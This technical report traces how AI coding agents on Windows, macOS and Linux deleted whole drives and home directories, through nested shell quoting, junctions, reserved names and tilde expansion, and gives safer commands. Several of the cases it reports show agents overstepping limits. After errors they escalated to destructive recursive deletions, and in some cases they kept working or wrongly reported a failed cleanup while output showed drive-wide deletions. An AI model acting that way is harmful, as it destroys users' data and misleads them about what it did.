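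The user later analysed these files with GLM-5.2, a language model, so the post's explanation may be partly the model's. The command and its output come from Cursor's database. The database also contains a remark from the agent's reasoning, which the user translated from Chinese: "rmdir, due to a quote problem, mistakenly deleted the C:\ root directory". The agent wrote this after the command had run, so it is an interpretation of the output, not a record of what the shells did.

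Cursor's log is consistent with a long deletion. The user put the command at 21:56, and Cursor logged at 22:09 and again at 22:18 that a folder it was watching had disappeared.

### From a quotation mark to a lone backslash

In JSON, C and bash, a backslash before a quotation mark makes the mark part of the string instead of ending it. Microsoft's *Parsing C Command-Line Arguments* gives this rule for programs written in C. In bash, the model's command would have worked as intended, because cmd.exe would have received `rmdir /s /q "c:\folder"` as a single string, with the path still in quotation marks.

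Neither PowerShell nor cmd.exe uses the backslash as an escape character. Microsoft's help page on PowerShell quoting says to include a quotation mark in a double-quoted string by putting a backtick in front of it or typing it twice. In cmd.exe, the first double quotation mark turns quoting on and the next one turns it off, as *what does single quoting do in windows batch files* explains.

The June report does not name the shell that received the command, but the semicolon points to PowerShell, which uses it to separate commands. cmd.exe does not. In Windows PowerShell 5.1, the command should go through these steps:

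1. The harness decodes the JSON. Cursor's record has `\\\"` in front of the path, which decodes to `\"`. The backslash was therefore part of the command itself and not left over from JSON.
2. PowerShell starts a string at the quotation mark before `rmdir`. The next quotation mark is the one in `\"`, just before `c:`. Because the backslash has no special meaning, this mark ends the string, which now contains `rmdir /s /q \`.
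3. PowerShell treats the text that follows as a separate argument. It consists of `c:\folder\` and a pair of quotation marks with nothing between them, which PowerShell drops.
4. PowerShell joins the arguments into one line for cmd.exe. It adds new quotation marks around the argument that contains spaces, which gives `cmd.exe /c "rmdir /s /q \" c:\folder\`.
5. cmd.exe removes that pair of quotation marks and is left with `rmdir /s /q \ c:\folder\`.
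6. `rmdir` accepts several folders on one line. It deletes everything it can under `\`, and then turns to `c:\folder\`.

PowerShell has to build a single line in step 4 because, according to a post on Microsoft's developer blog, Windows programs parse their own command lines. On Unix, the shell does this before it starts the program.

Step 5 follows the rule in *cmd*, Microsoft's reference page for cmd.exe. After `/c`, cmd.exe keeps the quotation marks only if the text meets five conditions, one of which is that the marks enclose the name of an executable file. `rmdir /s /q \` is not such a name, so cmd.exe removes the opening and closing marks and keeps any text after them, including the path of the folder the agent was trying to delete.

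| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Stored as JSON | `cmd /c \"rmdir /s /q \\\"c:\\folder\\\"\"` |
| After decoding | `cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"c:\folder\""` |
| Arguments in PowerShell | `/c` and `rmdir /s /q \` and `c:\folder\` |
| Line passed to cmd.exe | `cmd.exe /c "rmdir /s /q \" c:\folder\` |
| Command that cmd.exe runs | `rmdir /s /q \ c:\folder\` |

This trace is a reconstruction, because Cursor's database holds the model's text and the command's output but not the line that PowerShell passed to cmd.exe. Cursor staff have confirmed that this kind of quoting can turn the path into the root of the drive, but they have not published the steps in between. Anyone with Windows can check the quoting safely by running `cmd /c "echo \"c:\folder\""` in PowerShell 5.1, since `echo` only prints its arguments. If the trace is right, the output is `\ c:\folder\`.

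Only the backslashes before the inner quotes cause the damage. Without them, the command would be `cmd /c "rmdir /s /q "c:\folder""`, which looks wrong but would delete the right folder, provided the path contained no spaces or other special characters. PowerShell would still end the string early, but the string would contain only `rmdir /s /q` and a space, and cmd.exe would rejoin it to the path.

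### What the error output shows

When `rmdir` cannot delete a file, it prints the file's path. In June, the output was mostly lines such as `\PROGRA~1\CMAKE_~1\share\...`, each followed by the Chinese for "access denied". `PROGRA~1` is Windows's short form of `Program Files`, which the command should not have touched because it was supposed to delete only one empty folder on the desktop.

The paths in the output begin with a backslash and have no drive letter, as they would if the target were `\`. The user's description of this as the output of `rmdir /s /q C:\` is nearly right, but that command should print paths that begin with `C:\`.

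The difference affects which drive loses its files, because `C:\` always means the C: drive, while `\` means the drive of the working directory. In the June case the folder was on C: and the agent had probably been working there too, so either target would have meant the same drive. According to the trace, a command that named a folder on C: would empty D: if the shell were on D:. No reported case tests this, because in each the intended folder was on the drive that lost its files.

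The output also helps to show that the fault arises in PowerShell, which separates the backslash from the path before cmd.exe removes any quotation marks. The June user blamed cmd.exe for removing the outer quotation marks, and the Cursor staff member who replied also wrote that cmd.exe can resolve the path incorrectly. But if cmd.exe received the model's text unchanged, it would remove the first and last marks and pass `\"c:\folder\"` to `rmdir`. Without the remaining marks, this is `\c:\folder\`, which is not a valid path, so `rmdir` should report an error and delete nothing.

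The path in the Gemini CLI session started with `..` instead of a drive letter, so it would still have been valid with a stray backslash in front of it.

### Differences between PowerShell versions

Step 4 differs between PowerShell 5 and later versions. In a comment on Python's bug tracker, eryksun (2020) described a bug in PowerShell 5. When an argument ends in a backslash, PowerShell 5 adds the closing quotation mark without doubling the backslash. PowerShell 6 doubles it because most programs would otherwise read `\"` as a literal quotation mark.

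cmd.exe does not follow that convention and would keep both backslashes. In PowerShell 6 or later, the first target should therefore be `\\` instead of `\`. Two backslashes at the start of a path normally introduce the name of another computer on the network, so `rmdir` may fail there instead of deleting the drive. The June output fits version 5.1 better, since its paths start with a single backslash, but the user did not give the PowerShell version.

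A preview of PowerShell 7.2 also changed how arguments are passed, putting a backslash before each quotation mark that belongs in an argument. *Experimental feature PSNativeCommandArgumentPassing breaks cmd /c calls with embedded double quotes* notes that this is generally right for other programs but breaks `cmd /c`. One user's call to a batch file failed because cmd.exe looked for a program whose name began with `\"C:\Program Files (x86)`.

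*Add a Windows mode for native commands* (JamesWTruher, 2021) made the older method the default for cmd.exe on Windows, so a command with correctly placed backticks works in both PowerShell 5.1 and 7. The change does not fix a command with `\"`, because PowerShell splits the string before it passes anything on.

### The Cursor case of July 2026

Six weeks after the June wipe, the same form of command emptied another Cursor user's D: drive. Aleksey_Nm (2026), in *Agent Shell*, reported that a subagent, a second agent that the main one had started for part of the task, was converting an Excel file to Markdown. On 28 July it tried to delete its temporary folder:

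`cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"d:\Cursor_Projects\quiz-check\_tmp_xlsx_inspect\""`

The command ran for 41 seconds, and in that time the drive's change journal recorded about 210,000 deletions. The error output listed paths under `\CursorData`, `\Program Files\cursor` and `\System Volume Information`, again without a drive letter. The command finished with exit code 32, and a check found that the temporary folder still existed. The agent concluded that the cleanup had failed because the folder was in use. It was right about the temporary folder but overlooked the paths in the error output from the rest of the drive.

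One of the two causes Aleksey_Nm gave is a trailing backslash. In `"D:\path\folder\"`, the last backslash supposedly escapes the closing quotation mark, so the path does not end where it should. That can happen in programs that follow the C rules for parsing command-line arguments, but `rmdir` is built into cmd.exe, where a backslash does not escape a quotation mark. Typed directly into cmd.exe, `rmdir /s /q "D:\path\folder\"` would delete only that folder.

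The backslash before the opening quotation mark becomes the root of the drive. The last backslash in the command is part of the closing `\"`, not the model's path, and in the trace it ends up harmlessly at the end of the intended path. Removing only that last backslash would leave `cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"d:\folder""`, which should still delete from the root.

The other suggested cause is the working directory, which was the folder the agent was trying to delete. It determined which drive `\` referred to, but it did not make the deletion spread upwards, because a recursive deletion works downwards from its target and does not continue in the parent folder when the target is locked. Windows does not remove a folder that a running program is using as its working directory. This explains why the temporary folder survived, and it fits exit code 32, the Windows error for a file in use by another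 process.

A Cursor staff member told Aleksey_Nm that "your read on the cause is right" and that the quoting "can collapse so the delete resolves to the drive root". The trace supports that part of Aleksey_Nm's explanation. The reply did not mention the trailing backslash or the working directory.

### An unquoted space

Some accounts attribute the wipe to a space in a folder name instead. *Google Antigravity Data Loss Alert*, a post on the blog of the software vendor remio, applies this theory to Antigravity with the example `rmdir /s /q D:\AI Projects\MyAwesomeApp\.vite`. As with the path in the Antigravity case, splitting this one at the space does not produce the root, because the first target is `D:\AI`. The post adds that "in certain contexts" this may be interpreted as `D:\`, but does not say which contexts or why.

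The theory also cannot explain the Cursor cases, because neither the June nor the July path contains a space. Replacing spaces with underscores, as remio advises, would not have helped either user.

### The same command in other reports

The command appeared in Cursor before 2026. *Possible catastrophic deletion triggered by Remove-Item path expansion in Cursor* describes the F: drive case, from October 2025 or later. The agent first tried to delete a folder with PowerShell's own commands. When that didn't work, it ran `cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"f:\work\my-project\...`. The report's title names `Remove-Item` as the trigger, but this last command has the same form as those from June and July, and according to the trace it would empty the F: drive, which is the reported result.

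In May 2026, a Cursor user lost about 250 GB from the C: drive of a company's web server. According to *Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command*, the user had typed only "sync", to synchronise a code repository. The agent hit a permission problem and tried to solve it by passing `cmd /c "rd /s /q \"<path>\""` through PowerShell (`rd` is short for `rmdir`). The output showed deletions under `\inetpub\`, again without a drive letter, and the agent continued working. Although this was a production server rather than a personal computer, the command and the shells were the same.

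OpenAI's coding agent Codex has also produced the command. *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows* describes Codex trying to delete a small test folder called `qa,comma` on the E: drive by running `cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"qa,comma\""` from PowerShell. The command timed out after about 14 seconds, and almost everything in the workspace was gone, although the workspace folder still existed.

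The user guessed that the path had been lost between the shells and that `rmdir` had defaulted to `.`, the current folder, but without a path `rmdir` only prints a syntax error. In the trace, the first target is again `\`, because the intended folder's name doesn't affect the result.

But if the deletion started at the root of E:, other folders on the drive should have lost files too, and the report mentions only the workspace. The timeout may have stopped the command before it got further, or a sandbox may have protected everything outside the workspace. Knowing the state of the rest of the drive would help to decide between the two targets.

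The fault can also be in a script that the agent writes for the user to run. In February 2026, a Reddit user asked Codex for a PowerShell script to remove `pycache` folders, where Python stores compiled code. *Single character in AI generated script wipes developers hard drive* (Gizmochina, 2026) reports that the script deleted most of the F: drive, including project files and Docker data, and that backups restored only some of it. Both this article and *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error* (Herter, 2026) report that the script used a backslash where PowerShell needs a backtick, and that the command line interpreted the backslash as the root of the current drive. This explanation is consistent with the trace, but both articles rely on the Reddit post, so they don't confirm it independently.

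*Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* describes a less certain example. A user asked Codex to move a project folder, then found other files in `X:\Nekolyst Projects` missing. The command the user pasted began `cmd /c "rd /s /q "X:\Nekolyst Projects\VS Code Extensions\...` and, as printed, has no backslashes before the inner quotation marks. If Codex ran it in that form, PowerShell would split the path at its spaces, and the first target would be `X:\Nekolyst`, not the folder that lost files.

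The forum may have removed the backslashes, because Markdown, the text format that such forums use, drops a backslash before a quotation mark unless the writer marks the text as code. With the backslashes restored, the command would match the others and start at the root of the X: drive. The user recovered the files from a storage server and a synchronisation program.

### What Cursor and OpenAI changed

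Cursor staff have repeatedly acknowledged the fault, calling it "behavior we already know about on Windows" in June and "a pattern we're aware of and tracking" in July. *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows* describes a case in which the agent tried to delete one extension folder of the image-generation program ComfyUI but started from the root of the D: drive. A staff member agreed there that reviewing commands does not catch this case well. The path in the approval prompt is correct and changes only after the user approves it.

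The fault returned in a later build, 3.17.21. According to *Agent wiped D*, the user had asked the agent to delete files from the session, and a running program had locked some of them. The agent then ran `rmdir /s /q` through PowerShell and cmd.exe and deleted about 80 GB from the D: drive. Staff linked the report to their existing bug record and could not give a date for a fix. Cursor does not appear to have announced a fix by early December 2026.

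Another user in that thread suspected that Cursor had been opened on the whole D: drive, and advised opening it in a project folder to limit the damage. A staff member repeated this advice, but it does not help against this fault, because `\` means the root of the drive from any folder on it. In July, the shell was three folders below the root.

On 19 March 2026, OpenAI merged a change to Codex, *add specific tool guidance for Windows destructive commands* (iceweasel-oai, 2026), which added safety rules to the shell tool descriptions that Codex gives its model. Under these rules, the model should not collect paths in PowerShell and pass them to `cmd /c` for deletion or moving. It should use one shell from start to finish and check the full path before any recursive deletion.

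The change addresses the cause directly, but only by giving the model rules to read. It does not make the harness reject a command that breaks them. Codex users continued to report large deletions on Windows. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user running a later model, which they called "gpt sol5.6", reported losing 1.5 TB. The post includes no command, so it is unclear whether the same fault was responsible.

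### Commands that avoid the second shell

PowerShell can delete a folder without cmd.exe:

`Remove-Item -LiteralPath 'c:\folder' -Recurse -Force`

Single quotation marks are the safest choice here. PowerShell takes everything between them literally, except that an apostrophe in the name has to be typed twice.

In the June case, the agent did not need a recursive deletion, because it was treating the folder as empty. `Remove-Item -LiteralPath 'c:\folder'` removes an empty folder and prompts for confirmation if the folder contains anything. Even the misquoted `cmd /c` command would have been harmless without `/s`, because `rmdir` would have failed on a drive root that contained files.

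Python is another option:

`python -c "import shutil; shutil.rmtree(r'c:\folder')"`

The path is in single quotation marks inside a double-quoted string, so nothing needs escaping. The June agent quoted the path this way in the second half of its command, which checked whether the folder still existed. In the Antigravity thread *CRITICAL BUG*, a user who works on both Linux and Windows wrote that they prefer having the agent write Python scripts on Windows because the models handle PowerShell so badly.

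If a task really needs cmd.exe, two forms keep the quotation marks in place:

- ``cmd /c "rmdir /s /q `"c:\folder`""`` uses the backtick that PowerShell expects.
- `cmd --% /c rmdir /s /q "c:\folder"` uses the stop-parsing symbol. As Microsoft (2014) explains in its help text on PowerShell's parsing, the symbol tells PowerShell not to interpret what follows. It also covers a semicolon and any command after it, so the agent would have to run its check separately.

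All of these commands will still delete the wrong folder if the model supplies the wrong path. `Remove-Item` also fails at times. *Avoid buggy Remove-Item -Recurse in PsWriter.RmDir*, a fix for GitLab's build software, describes occasional "directory is not empty" errors, which occur because PowerShell does not always delete a folder's contents before the folder itself.

An agent's response to an error can be more dangerous than the error itself. In the October 2025 case, the agent turned to `cmd /c` after PowerShell's own commands failed. The May 2026 wipe followed a permission problem, and the wipe in build 3.17.21 followed a locked file. In all three cases, the agent could have avoided the second shell by running `Remove-Item` again on the same path or leaving the folder in place.

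## Brackets, linked folders and reserved names on Windows

The folder that Cursor's agent failed to delete with PowerShell in October 2025 had square brackets in its name. According to public accounts, the brackets themselves caused the wipe of the F: drive, and linked folders and reserved file names caused wipes in 2026. Of the three, only a linked folder can by itself make a deletion reach files outside the folder the agent named. Brackets and reserved names usually make a deletion fail, and the danger comes from the commands the agent tries next.

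### Square brackets in a PowerShell path

Web frameworks such as Next.js use a folder named `[id]` for the code behind addresses such as `/posts/17` and `/posts/18`. The brackets mark the part that varies. In PowerShell, brackets in a path are a wildcard that matches one character from the set inside them, according to Microsoft's *about_Wildcards*, so `[bc]ook` matches `book` and `cook`. The path `[id]` therefore matches a folder named `i` or `d`, but not one named `[id]`.

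`Remove-Item` accepts wildcards in its `-Path` parameter, which it also uses when a command names no parameter. As Microsoft's *Remove-Item* explains, `-LiteralPath` takes the path exactly as typed. Suppose that `D:\site\posts` contains four folders named `[id]`, `id`, `i` and `d`, and that each command below also includes `-Recurse -Force`:

| Path given to `Remove-Item` | Folders deleted |
|---|---|
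| `-Path 'D:\site\posts\[id]'` | `i` and `d` |
| `-Path 'D:\site\posts\[id]*'` | `i`, `d` and `id` |
| ``-Path 'D:\site\posts\`[id`]'`` | `[id]` |
| `-LiteralPath 'D:\site\posts\[id]'` | `[id]` |

The backticks in the third row work only inside single quotation marks. Inside double quotation marks, PowerShell removes them before passing the text to `-Path`, so the brackets act as wildcards again.

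Few projects have folders with one-letter names, so the first command usually finds nothing to delete. PowerShell doesn't treat this as an error, so it prints nothing, just as it does after a successful deletion. `Test-Path -Path` uses the same wildcards, so it can return "False" for a folder that still exists.

### The F: drive case

The Cursor user had allowed the agent to run commands automatically. According to *Possible catastrophic deletion triggered by Remove-Item path expansion in Cursor*, the agent said deletion wasn't working correctly, and it ran four commands. The target was `[variationId]\sub-episodes\[episodeId]`, ten levels below the root of the F: drive.

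1. `Remove-Item -Path` with the full path, `-Recurse` and `-Force`. PowerShell looked for a folder whose name was a single letter from "variationId", and probably found none. The command also included `-ErrorAction SilentlyContinue`, which hides most error messages.
2. `Get-ChildItem`, which lists a folder's contents. This time the agent put each bracket inside its own pair of brackets. A reply in the PowerShell forum thread *Does anyone know why the following command treats the dollar sign as a wildcard instead of a literal* recommends this method for matching special characters literally, so the path was now correct.
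3. Two more `Remove-Item` commands with the corrected path, one for a subfolder named `dialogues` and one for `[episodeId]` itself. Neither included `-Recurse`, so PowerShell would have asked before deleting a folder with contents. Microsoft notes that even `-Confirm:$false` does not suppress the question.
4. `cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"f:\work\...\""`, with the full path inside the inner quotation marks.

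The first command could not have reached the root of the drive. A PowerShell wildcard matches names within one folder and cannot match a backslash or move up to the parent folder. PowerShell leaves the part of the path before the first bracket as typed. At worst, the command would have deleted a folder with a one-letter name inside `sub-episodes`, which would itself be inside a one-letter folder under `variations`. `-Recurse` has a known bug in older versions of Windows, but that bug makes the command leave some files behind.

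The second command deletes nothing, and the third could not delete a non-empty folder without confirmation. That leaves the fourth, whose nested quotation marks turn a path into the root of the drive. Brackets have no special meaning in cmd.exe. They probably contributed to the loss by making the first command fail, which led the agent to keep trying until it reached `cmd /c`.

Zhong and colleagues attribute the wipe to the unescaped brackets in `Remove-Item`, but neither they nor the user explains how a wildcard would reach the root. The user's report includes no output from any of the four commands, so the quoting explanation is also an inference, though a better supported one. The bracket behaviour can be checked safely by adding `-WhatIf` to `Remove-Item`, which makes PowerShell list what it would delete without deleting it.

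Brackets came up again in 2026, after a Cursor agent deleted a user's Documents folder. In *Critical incident*, a Cursor staff member said a possible cause was that cmd.exe and PowerShell inconsistently handle the symbols in `[locale]` and `(auth)`, which were part of the command's path, but did not reproduce the deletion. Brackets alone could not have redirected the command from the repository to Documents, for the same reason as in the F: drive case. A quoting mistake, which the staff member also mentioned, could have done so.

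### Deleting a folder that contains a link

A junction is a folder entry that points to another folder, and most programs treat it as an ordinary folder. If `shared` is a junction to `D:\photos`, opening `shared` shows the photos. The photos exist only once, so deleting them through `shared` deletes the originals.

Whether a deletion follows the junction depends on the command:

| Command | Result |
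|---|---|
| `rmdir shared` | Removes the link |
| `rmdir /s /q shared` | Removes only the link on current versions of Windows |
| `Remove-Item shared -Recurse -Force` | Removes only the link in PowerShell 7; some older versions also delete the photos |
| `Remove-Item shared\* -Recurse -Force` | Deletes everything in `D:\photos` |
| `del /q shared` | Deletes the files in `D:\photos` but not its subfolders |

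The last two commands go through the link because they target the folder's contents, not the folder itself. By contrast, Python's `shutil.rmtree` has left the targets of junctions alone since version 3.8.

Many JavaScript projects contain junctions that their developers didn't create by hand. The package manager pnpm keeps one copy of each package and links it into the folders that need it, using junctions on Windows. In a monorepo, a repository that holds several related packages, pnpm also links those packages to one another.

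Working with coding agents is another reason to delete such folders often. Anthropic suggests running each Claude Code session in its own Git worktree, a separate working directory that shares the repository's history, so that one session can build a feature while another fixes a bug. When the work is done, the user or the agent removes the worktree and everything in it.

Suppose that the worktree `C:\work\fix-login` contains a junction, `node_modules\ui`, to the folder `C:\work\main\packages\ui`. A program that deletes the worktree goes through these steps:

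1. It lists the worktree's contents and finds `node_modules\ui`, which Windows reports as a folder with an extra mark showing that it is a link.
2. If the program checks for the mark, it removes the link and moves on.
3. If it doesn't, it opens the link and deletes the files it finds there. They disappear from `C:\work\main`, where the user may have unsaved changes to the repository.

The program's own log would look normal. It would show paths such as `C:\work\fix-login\node_modules\ui\button.js`, all of them apparently inside the worktree.

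### The worktree report and Anthropic's fix

Issue 29249 on Claude Code's GitHub page describes a larger loss of this kind. According to a summary by Zhong and colleagues, Claude Code followed junctions while removing worktrees of a pnpm monorepo and permanently deleted the user's Windows profile folders. A profile contains folders such as Documents and Desktop. GitHub numbers issues in the order people open them, and this number suggests the issue dates from about February 2026, after the 2025 wipes.

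Anthropic later fixed the underlying fault. According to its July 2026 release notes, removing a worktree on Windows could delete files outside the worktree if it contained a junction or a directory symlink, a similar kind of link. The junction is therefore the best confirmed of the three causes, although the notes do not mention issue 29249.

The summary omits how the deletion reached Documents. pnpm's links normally lead to its package store or to other packages in the project, so following them would destroy only packages or source code. At least one link must have led to the user's profile or to a folder above it. Running `dir /al /s` in the worktree would have listed its links and shown which one.

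Windows's own Disk Cleanup also had this fault and followed junctions until Microsoft patched it, as STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-21420* describes. An attacker could plant a junction in a folder due for cleaning and redirect the deletion, which ran with administrator rights. Disk Cleanup lacked Redirection Guard, which stops a program from following junctions that less privileged programs have created. That protection would not help with worktrees, because pnpm and the agent normally run with the same privileges.

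pnpm has a safer command for its own folders. `pnpm clean` deletes the contents of `node_modules` throughout a project without following junctions, so a user can run it before removing a worktree. But pnpm warns that a project can define its own script named `clean`, which then runs instead and may not take the same care.

### Wipes on computers with linked folders

Finding a junction on a computer does not prove that a deletion went through it. In *Agent Shell*, the July 2026 report of an emptied D: drive, Aleksey_Nm ruled out a junction from the AppData folder to D: as the cause. The error output supports that conclusion, because its paths started at the root of the drive. A deletion through a junction would have listed paths that began with the temporary folder.

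Another 2026 case is harder to judge. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user who had mapped Downloads, Documents and Videos from C: to D: lost about 240 GB. The user had asked Codex to move a copy of PowerShell's source code to D:, which had more space. Partway through, the agent reported that it could no longer find Git.

The mapped folders make a junction an obvious possible cause, but Windows can also relocate these folders through a setting that creates no junction. The user also lost other folders on D: and found that Git was gone. The post doesn't include the command that was run, so a deletion that followed a link is only one possible explanation.

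### How a file named nul appears

Windows reserves certain names for devices, including `CON`, `PRN`, `AUX`, `NUL` and `COM1`, according to Atlassian's *"error: invalid path" during git clone to Windows client*. These names are still reserved when they have an extension. Atlassian gives the example of a repository that could not be checked out on Windows because it contained a file named `con.h`. `NUL` is the null device, which discards whatever a program writes to it.

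Programmers use the null device to hide output they don't need. In cmd.exe, `command > nul 2>&1` discards both the normal output and the error messages. On Unix the device is `/dev/null`.

Claude Code's issue 4928, probably from about August 2025 judging by its number, reports files named `nul` that users could not delete. A commenter quoted by Rick Strahl, a software developer who had received puzzling error reports about `\\.\nul`, explained that Claude Code runs its commands on Windows in Git Bash, a version of bash that comes with Git. Because the operating system is Windows, the model writes `> nul`, but Git Bash treats `nul` as an ordinary file name and creates a file. Zhong and colleagues wrongly attribute the files to Unix-style redirection to `/dev/null`, which would have worked in Git Bash.

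The fault is easy to reproduce by running `echo test > nul` in Git Bash. A Cursor user on Windows 10 described the same files in *LLM Generates Undeletable NUL Files in Workspace*, so the fault is not limited to Claude Code.

The file does no damage by itself, but File Explorer and most Windows programs treat its name as the `NUL` device and cannot delete it. Git for Windows also rejects it. Schindelin explained in the notes to a change in Git's code that Git should refuse any path containing `NUL` because it is not a valid file name on Windows. A user or agent who wants a clean repository therefore has a reason to try stronger deletion commands.

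### The K: drive case

According to Zhong and colleagues, issue 17836 on the GitHub page of OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, describes one such attempt, in which an agent used `rmdir` on `nul` and recursively deleted all the project folders on the K: drive. The issue number suggests a date of about March 2026, so this case also comes from after 2025.

The reserved name cannot explain the loss on its own. Windows treats `nul` as the device even when a folder precedes it, as in `K:\site\nul`. The command `rmdir /s /q nul` should therefore print an error and delete nothing. As with the brackets, some other fault must have changed the target.

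Nested quotation marks are one possible cause. If the agent was working in PowerShell and passed a quoted path to `cmd /c`, the deletion would have started at the root of K:, which fits the reported result. This is a guess, because the summary includes neither the shell nor the full command, and nobody appears to have published a reproduction.

### A folder named with three dots

A Cursor user reported a similar problem with a different kind of name in the 2026 post *Deleting all files from a disk using an agent*. The user was programming in Go when a folder shown as "..." appeared in Git. The agent tried to delete it, and the user lost 1 TB of work files.

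The user blamed the folder's name, though this explanation is unconfirmed. The name could change the target because Windows normally drops any dots at the end of a path, so `D:\site\...` becomes `D:\site\`, the folder that contains the one the agent meant to delete. This moves the deletion up by only one level, so it would empty the whole disk only if the oddly named folder was directly in the root.

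### Deleting such files safely

A path that begins with `\\?\` bypasses Windows's usual parsing of names, so it can refer to a real file named `nul` or a real folder named `...`. *How to Remove Windows NUL File* (2026) gives this command for cmd.exe:

`del "\\?\F:\full\path\to\nul"`

For PowerShell, the same guide uses `Remove-Item -Path` with the prefix. `-LiteralPath` is safer, because the question mark in the prefix is itself a wildcard:

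`Remove-Item -LiteralPath '\\?\F:\full\path\to\nul' -Force`

In Git Bash, `rm nul` is enough, since the shell that created the file can also access it. None of these commands is recursive, and deleting a single file never requires a recursive command. Without `/s`, `rmdir "\\?\D:\site\..."` removes the folder named with three dots if it is empty and otherwise stops with an error.

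## How rm -rf reached the home directory on macOS and Linux

On macOS and Linux, a single shell working correctly can cause a wipe, whereas many of the Windows wipes began when two shells interpreted the same quotation marks differently. The shell replaces `~` with the path to the home directory, and `rm` deletes that path. The plainest example is rediron78's loss in May 2025, where the reported command, `rm -rf ~/`, had no other target. In other cases, `~/` came at the end of a list of project folders, the agent was trying to delete a folder named `~`, or the deletion started at the root of the file system and reached the home directory on the way.

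### From a tilde to a full path

Bash and zsh first split a command line into words at the spaces. If a word is an unquoted `~` or begins with `~/`, the shell replaces the tilde with the value of the `HOME` variable. For a user named alice, this is normally `/Users/alice` on a Mac and `/home/alice` on Linux. The shell then starts `rm` and passes it the resulting arguments.

`rm` attaches no meaning to a tilde. If it receives `~`, it looks for a file or folder of that name in the working directory. If it receives `/Users/alice`, nothing in the argument shows whether the model wrote out the path or a single character. Suppose that alice's working directory is `/Users/alice/project`:

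| Written after `rm -rf` | What `rm` receives | What it deletes |
|---|---|---|
| `~` | `/Users/alice` | The home directory |
| `~/` | `/Users/alice/` | The home directory |
| `~/old` | `/Users/alice/old` | One folder in the home directory |
| `~ /old` | `/Users/alice` and `/old` | The home directory, then a folder in the root |
| `"$HOME"` | `/Users/alice` | The home directory |
| `"~"`, `'~'` or `\~` | `~` | A folder named `~` in the project |
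| `./~` | `./~` | A folder named `~` in the project |

Single and double quotation marks both keep a tilde literal, but the shell still expands variables inside double ones, so `"$HOME"` still means the home directory. In an ordinary argument, the shell expands a tilde only at the start of a word, so `./~` needs no quotation marks. Running `echo ~ ./~ "~"` shows the difference without deleting anything.

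In the December 2025 wipe of a Mac, a space before `~/` made the home directory a separate target of `rm -rf`. Without that space, the command would have ended in `plan/~/`, a path inside the project folder `plan`. Docker blames the wipe on "one trailing slash" and explains `~/` as everything inside the home directory, but `rm -rf ~` would have deleted the same files.

### A stray ~/ at the end of a list

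In that case, the Reddit user LovesWorkin had asked Claude Code to clean up the packages in an old repository. The command, as Willison quoted it from Claude's later explanation, was `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. If the user had been alice, the shell would have turned this into:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ /Users/alice/`

`rm` works through its arguments from left to right, so it would have deleted the three project folders first and then started on the home directory, which probably contained the rest of the repository. Claude's explanation in the Reddit post fits this order. It lists the desktop, the keychain (where macOS stores passwords) and Claude's own credentials among the losses, and mentions a final error about a deleted working directory, so the deletion had apparently reached the folder where the agent was working.

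According to a Hacker News thread that frontpage copied, LovesWorkin wrote in a reply that the agent was in "yolo mode", so the command would have run without approval. Two commenters in the thread suspected that the user had made up the story.

A person who saw the command might have approved it. The developer Walker wrote that its first half looks fine, and that a reader would have to be even more careful if it were part of a larger script. The order of the arguments can also defeat a filter. In *Claude Code Deleted a User's Entire Home Directory*, Yurukusa suggests blocking any command containing `rm -rf ~`. That filter would miss this command because three folder names come between `-rf` and the tilde.

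Nobody has established why the model added `~/`. Docker suggests the model may have extended the cleanup to the home directory, treated `~/` as a harmless separator, or reproduced a pattern from its training data.

Another possibility is that the repository contained a folder named `~`. All four targets end in a slash, as folder names do in `ls -F` output. The folder would have appeared there as `~/` alongside `tests/`, `patches/` and `plan/`, and an agent that copied the four names into an `rm` command would have produced the reported line. This is a guess, because Claude's explanation includes no such listing.

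About six months earlier, Cursor with Gemini 2.5 Pro had run `rm -rf /crushwork ~/` on another Mac. *Cursor tried to wipe my computer* says the agent added the root directory as a second argument, but `~/` is the home directory. The agent may have mistakenly split `~/crushwork` into two arguments, since macOS does not normally let users create folders like `/crushwork` in the root of the file system. If `/crushwork` did not exist, `-f` suppressed the error and `rm` moved on to the home directory.

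When the user tried to interrupt the agent, Cursor displayed a message saying it had no internet access. The user suspected that the command had already deleted Cursor's key. Another person in the thread reported the same thing with the same model, but restored everything from Time Machine, macOS's built-in backup program.

A related Cursor thread, *FIX THIS*, quotes a report of `rm -rf /that-folder ~/`. The model was again Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the losses again included the desktop and the keychain. The user stopped the command partway through. `/that-folder` looks like a placeholder, so the report may describe one of the same two incidents. One commenter complained that agents add `-f` so often and wished they would at least use `-v`, which makes `rm` print each path it deletes. A user watching the terminal could then see home-directory paths and stop the command sooner.

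### A folder named ~

In issue 12637 on Claude Code's GitHub page, dated 28 November 2025, the agent was trying to delete a folder literally named `~`, not the home directory. According to Docker, it had earlier created that folder by mistake. It ran `rm -rf ~` without quotation marks around the `~`, so the shell replaced the `~` with the path of the user's home directory.

Docker's account contains some errors. For example, Docker says this issue came two weeks after one it dates to 21 October, but the gap was more than five weeks. The mechanism it describes, however, follows directly from the shell's rules.

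A folder named `~` appears when a path with a tilde reaches a program that does not expand it, because the operating system treats `~` as an ordinary name. In Python, `os.makedirs("~/reports")` creates a folder named `~` in the working directory, with `reports` inside it, unless the code first calls `os.path.expanduser`. A harness's built-in file-writing tool can do the same if it passes the model's path to the operating system unchanged. In a shell, putting the tilde in quotation marks also prevents it from being expanded.

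Suppose that an agent is working in `/Users/alice/project` and wants to save some reports in alice's home directory:

1. It runs `mkdir -p "~/reports"`. Because of the quotation marks, the shell leaves the tilde alone, and `mkdir` creates `/Users/alice/project/~/reports`.
2. Later, the agent lists the project and finds `~/` among its folders. It correctly concludes that the folder does not belong there.
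3. It runs `rm -rf ~`.
4. The shell finds an unquoted tilde and replaces it. `rm` receives `-rf` and `/Users/alice`.
5. `rm` deletes alice's documents, settings and projects. The stray folder goes too, because the project is inside the home directory.

The agent's plan was sensible in both steps, but its quoting was wrong. In the first step, it quoted a tilde that the shell should have expanded, and in the third, it failed to quote a tilde that should have stayed literal.

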